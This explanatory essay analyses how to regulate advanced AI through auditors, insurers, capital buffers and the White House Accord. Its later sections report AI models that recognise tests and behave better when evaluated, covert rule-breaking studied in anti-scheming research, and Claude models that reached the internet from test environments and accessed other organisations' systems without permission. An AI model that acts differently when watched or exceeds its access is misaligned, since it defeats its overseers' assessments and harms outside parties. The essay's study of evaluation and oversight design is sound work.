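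Placing evaluators inside companies would help with the lack of information that Reed and colleagues describe, because outside testers can't easily see a model's failures during development. The power to block training would also help address dangers that arise before any customer uses the model. A bank-style buffer would address these dangers only if the developer had to hold the capital before training started.

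This would give developers a different financial incentive than a buffer would. If a model that fails can't go ahead, its developer has a strong reason to reach the required standard but little reason to exceed it, as under a negligence rule. If every developer had to wait the same time, the wait would work like a flat fee. Lawmakers could reward safer designs by shortening the wait for developers with better test results, but they would have to trust the tests to measure differences in safety above the minimum.

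Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", where an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Required testing can favour large companies, even if their support for it is sincere. A $10m testing programme would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10bn, and 10% for one that takes in $100m. Lawmakers could reduce that advantage by exempting companies whose models are far behind the frontier, or by paying for the tests from a levy on revenue.

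## Can a developer pass the tests without a robust system?

When a company gains money or permission from a good test result, it can make its system safer or just improve the result. In the running example, the hedged design became slightly more profitable than the lean design when it needed only $5m of capital and the lean design needed $50m. But if those amounts depended on a stress test, the lean firm might qualify for the lower one by spending $0.5m a year preparing for the test, without changing its chance of an accident.

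| Design and test result | Annual profit |
|---|---|
| Lean design, poor result | $7.5m |
| Hedged design, good result | $7.75m |
| Lean design, good result after preparation | $9.25m |

The firm would prepare for the test and keep the lean design. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Engineers whose job is to raise a score will try many changes and keep the ones that raise it, and some of those changes won't reduce real harm.

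A weak system can pass because its developer knows the test and has tuned the system to it, or because the assessor is lenient. The system may also recognise the test and behave better than it does in ordinary use.

### Tuning to a known test

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an official emissions test. It could do this because the tests followed a fixed pattern in a laboratory. The software turned the pollution controls up during a test, so the cars passed. On the road it turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

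Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by using portable equipment to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and confessed only when American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. The scandal has cost it more than €30bn.

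Carmakers could also do well in tests without breaking the law, for example by choosing favourable tyres and temperatures, so banning software like Volkswagen's would not have closed the gap between test results and emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that new European cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in official tests in 2001, and about 42% more by 2015.

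AI developers can tune to tests too. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. That version came second, while the one Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd. Meta had said that its entry was experimental, and the ranking measures what users like, not safety. But if two versions of a model can score so differently, a safety certificate should apply only to the exact version and settings that the assessor tested.

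Suppose a regulator publishes the 1,000 forged invoices in its stress test, and the lean payments agent floods the banks with orders in 100 cases. The developer trains a filter on those invoices and cuts the failures to ten, which matches the hedged design's score. On 1,000 new forgeries, the agent might still fail 95 times. A firm payment limit would have worked on the new forgeries too. Tuning to a test is harmless when the easiest way to pass is also a good way to prevent the accident. German banks had an easier option than reducing their risk, since they could cut their capital requirements by lowering their own estimates of it.

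### Auditors chosen by the companies they check

An assessor that depends on a client for business has a reason to report a better result than it found. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether different rules could change that. Highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit yearly audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

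The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Yet factories and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the pollution readings, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them all.

The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to use these private auditors. In a random half of them, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

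- The factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- A separate technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on its accuracy, as measured by those visits.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Auditors were 80% less likely to make such false reports under the new system. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors.

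Average pollution at the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an honest report.

Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Pollution is also easier to check than AI risk. A second team can sample the same chimney a few weeks later, but nobody can directly measure a 1% annual chance of an accident, so a second team could only repeat the tests behind the estimate.

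Repeat checks matter because accidents rarely expose a lenient auditor. Suppose an auditor earns $0.2m a year from the lean payments firm and would lose the client by reporting honestly. If only an accident could expose a false report, and the chance of that is 1% a year, the penalty would have to exceed $20m to outweigh the profit ($0.2m divided by 1%). With a 20% annual chance of a repeat test that always detects a false report, a penalty of just over $1m would be enough.

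### Licensed verifiers or insurers?

Governments often know less about advanced AI than the companies they want to regulate. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments decide which outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to hire one of these regulators. Competition would encourage the regulators to find better and cheaper methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that missed the government's targets.

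The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would audit how they manage risk and report to federal officials. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot program with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Illinois has ordered an audit of AI developers, but the profession needed to do it doesn't exist, according to a complaint presented in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* (Bramwell, 2026).

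Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. He compares the verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that competed to approve risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but only if its officials knew enough to question the verifier's technical judgment. Weil argues that a government with such officials would have much less need for private verifiers.

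Developers gain more from lenient testing when the certificate they earn protects them from lawsuits. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have offered such protection. A lean firm with that protection would again have no financial reason to add the hedge. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

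Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and have their insurers assess the risk, which they lose money by misjudging. An insurer that covered the full $500m and mistook the lean design for the hedged one would undercharge by $4.5m a year, more than 20 times what the auditor in the earlier example would earn by lying. The insurer could hire the same experts a verifier would, but they would answer to a company that pays for their mistakes.

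However, the developer would still choose its insurer, and insurers can also compete by being lenient. Many cyber insurers did this by accepting questionnaires instead of inspecting security. An insurer that undercharged the lean firm would have a 95% chance of going five years without a claim, so its managers could collect their bonuses and leave before anyone noticed the mistake.

Even honest insurers would disagree about the risk, and the developer would tend to choose the most optimistic one. Suppose five insurers estimate the lean design's expected claims at $3m to $7m a year, and their average of $5m is correct. A firm using the lean design would buy from the cheapest insurer and earn $7m. If that insurer also underestimated the hedged design's risk by 40%, a firm using the hedged design would pay $0.3m and earn $7.7m, so the safer design would still be more profitable. Insurers can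 therefore make fairly large mistakes without reversing the incentive, as long as they can tell the designs apart.

Weil accepts that an insurer's financial risk isn't enough to make it a good assessor. He wants policyholders to bear part of each loss and insurers to hold enough capital for the claims they might face. He also concedes that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor in a catastrophe too large for it to cover. For those risks, he would require insurers to publish their assessments and hold them liable for false ones, alongside government oversight.

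His proposal is strongest for losses that insurers can pay, but current insurance policies for AI cover far less than the $500m in the example. Meanwhile, a government could apply Gujarat's approach to licensed verifiers by assigning them at random, paying them from a levy on developers and hiring another team to repeat some of their tests. It would still need experts to design the repeat tests, though fewer than it would need to assess every developer itself.

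### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 will choose their own auditors. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document calls for each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

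The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

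According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also leaves open who is qualified to be an auditor, what counts as independence and how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, a firm could help design a developer's controls and then judge whether they work. Desai's company sells AI assessments, so it would probably benefit from stricter rules on who can be an auditor. But another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), makes the related point that careful auditors need protection from rivals who undercut them with careless work.

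This is close to Gujarat's original system but has weaker penalties. A factory in Gujarat could lose its water and electricity for failing to submit an audit. The board committee helps somewhat, because managers will find it harder to hide a bad report from directors who receive it themselves. But the company also has a reason to hire an auditor who writes mild reports, because a written warning could later help a victim in court.

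### Models that recognise tests

Even a strict auditor can misjudge an AI model that behaves differently during the test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it to.

How much this distorts a result depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much it changes its behaviour when it does. Suppose the lean payments agent sends the false orders for 10% of forged invoices in ordinary use, but for 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognised 29% of tests, the measured rate would be 7.4%. If it recognised 90%, the rate would be 1.9%, not far above the hedged agent's 1%. If recognising a test didn't change its behaviour, the measured rate would be an accurate 10%.

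Models are fairly good at telling tests from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, confirmed that the most advanced models can often recognise tests.

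Developers also report how often models suspect they are being tested. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 said that the model mentioned being tested in about 13% of conversations in an automated audit. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, researchers also examined the model's internal activity and found that it privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic called the rates for Mythos 5 significant and said that the model didn't always mention its suspicions.

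These percentages don't form a trend, because one is based on what a model wrote and the other on what researchers inferred from its internal activity. Artificial scenarios are also easier to recognise as tests than realistic ones. A model may wrongly suspect that it is being tested, and if it were just as suspicious with real customers, its suspicion wouldn't make the test misleading.

Findings are mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they were more aware of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also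 cites a study by Nayan and colleagues that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

These results may all be correct for the models and tasks involved, so an assessor can't subtract a standard amount from every test score. It would have to measure the change in behaviour for each model and for the kind of harm it is assessing.

Some assessors have already decided that they couldn't trust their results. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme test scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's responses had often mentioned that it was being tested, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognized tests without mentioning them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an advanced model mentioned being tested so often that an outside evaluator declined to judge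 whether it was misaligned. If capital requirements or permission to release had depended on either assessment, a regulator would have needed a rule for a test with no usable result. Counting it as a failure, rather than a pass, would avoid rewarding models that are hard to assess, but it could block a safe one.

Limits outside the model, such as a bank's cap on payments, are less vulnerable to this problem. An assessor can test the bank's software separately, so the assessment depends less on how the agent behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

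### Secret tests and fair notice

Assessors can make it harder to tune a system to the tests by keeping the test cases secret and changing them often. But secrecy also makes it harder for developers to challenge mistakes or know what to improve. The same conflict arose over bank stress tests.

A regulator could partly solve this by running its tests like a driving test, where learners know the rules of the road and the skills they must show, but not which hazards they will meet. It could announce that it will test payments agents against forged invoices, stolen passwords and faulty software, and publish how it scores each result. It would keep the actual invoices secret until after the test, then let the developer inspect them and appeal.

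Once the developer has seen the invoices, the assessor has to replace them. If each one cost $50 to write and check, 1,000 new invoices every quarter would cost $200,000 a year. A developer could still tune its system to the announced types of attack, so some scenarios would need to use unannounced types. The regulator might use those to look for weaknesses without attaching an automatic charge to them. That would be fairer to developers but would give them less reason to prepare for surprises.

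Keeping tests secret doesn't stop a model from recognising a test it hasn't seen before if the test looks artificial. Li and colleagues' benchmark can measure how easily models recognise a set of tests, so assessors could drop the most obvious ones. They could make others more realistic by basing them on records of real use, though customers would have to trust the assessors with private information.

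### Checks after a system has passed

Random re-tests can reveal whether an assessor was careful and whether a developer has changed its system since the first test. If a full assessment costs $1m, repeating one in five adds an average of $0.2m per assessment. Re-tests also give more people access to confidential models. The team running the re-test should write its own scenarios, or it could miss the same weakness as the first team.

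Regulators can also compare test results with what happens in use, as happened in the Volkswagen road tests. If a test predicts one wrong payment in 10,000, a million payments should include about 100 wrong ones. Finding 500 in the logs would be strong evidence that the test had missed something. This works only if the company keeps reliable records as events happen. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without such records, oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late.

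Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. If capital requirements had depended on that rating, disclosing the incidents would have cost the company money. A regulator that set capital requirements this way would therefore have to penalise hiding incidents more heavily than reporting them.

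Penalties for failures that contradict a passed test pose a similar problem, because an honest firm can be unlucky. The hedged payments service still has a 0.1% annual chance of causing the accident. A regulator could reserve the largest penalties for firms that gamed the test, but it would then have to prove that they did.

Waiting for an accident also makes the penalty hard to collect. In the table at the start of this section, the lean firm gains $1.5m a year over the hedged one by tuning its system to the test. If nothing but the accident could expose the tuning, removing that gain would take a penalty of more than $150m, three times the assets of the $50m firm. With a 20% annual chance of a re-test that reliably exposed the tuning, a penalty of just over $7.5m would be enough, and the firm could afford it.
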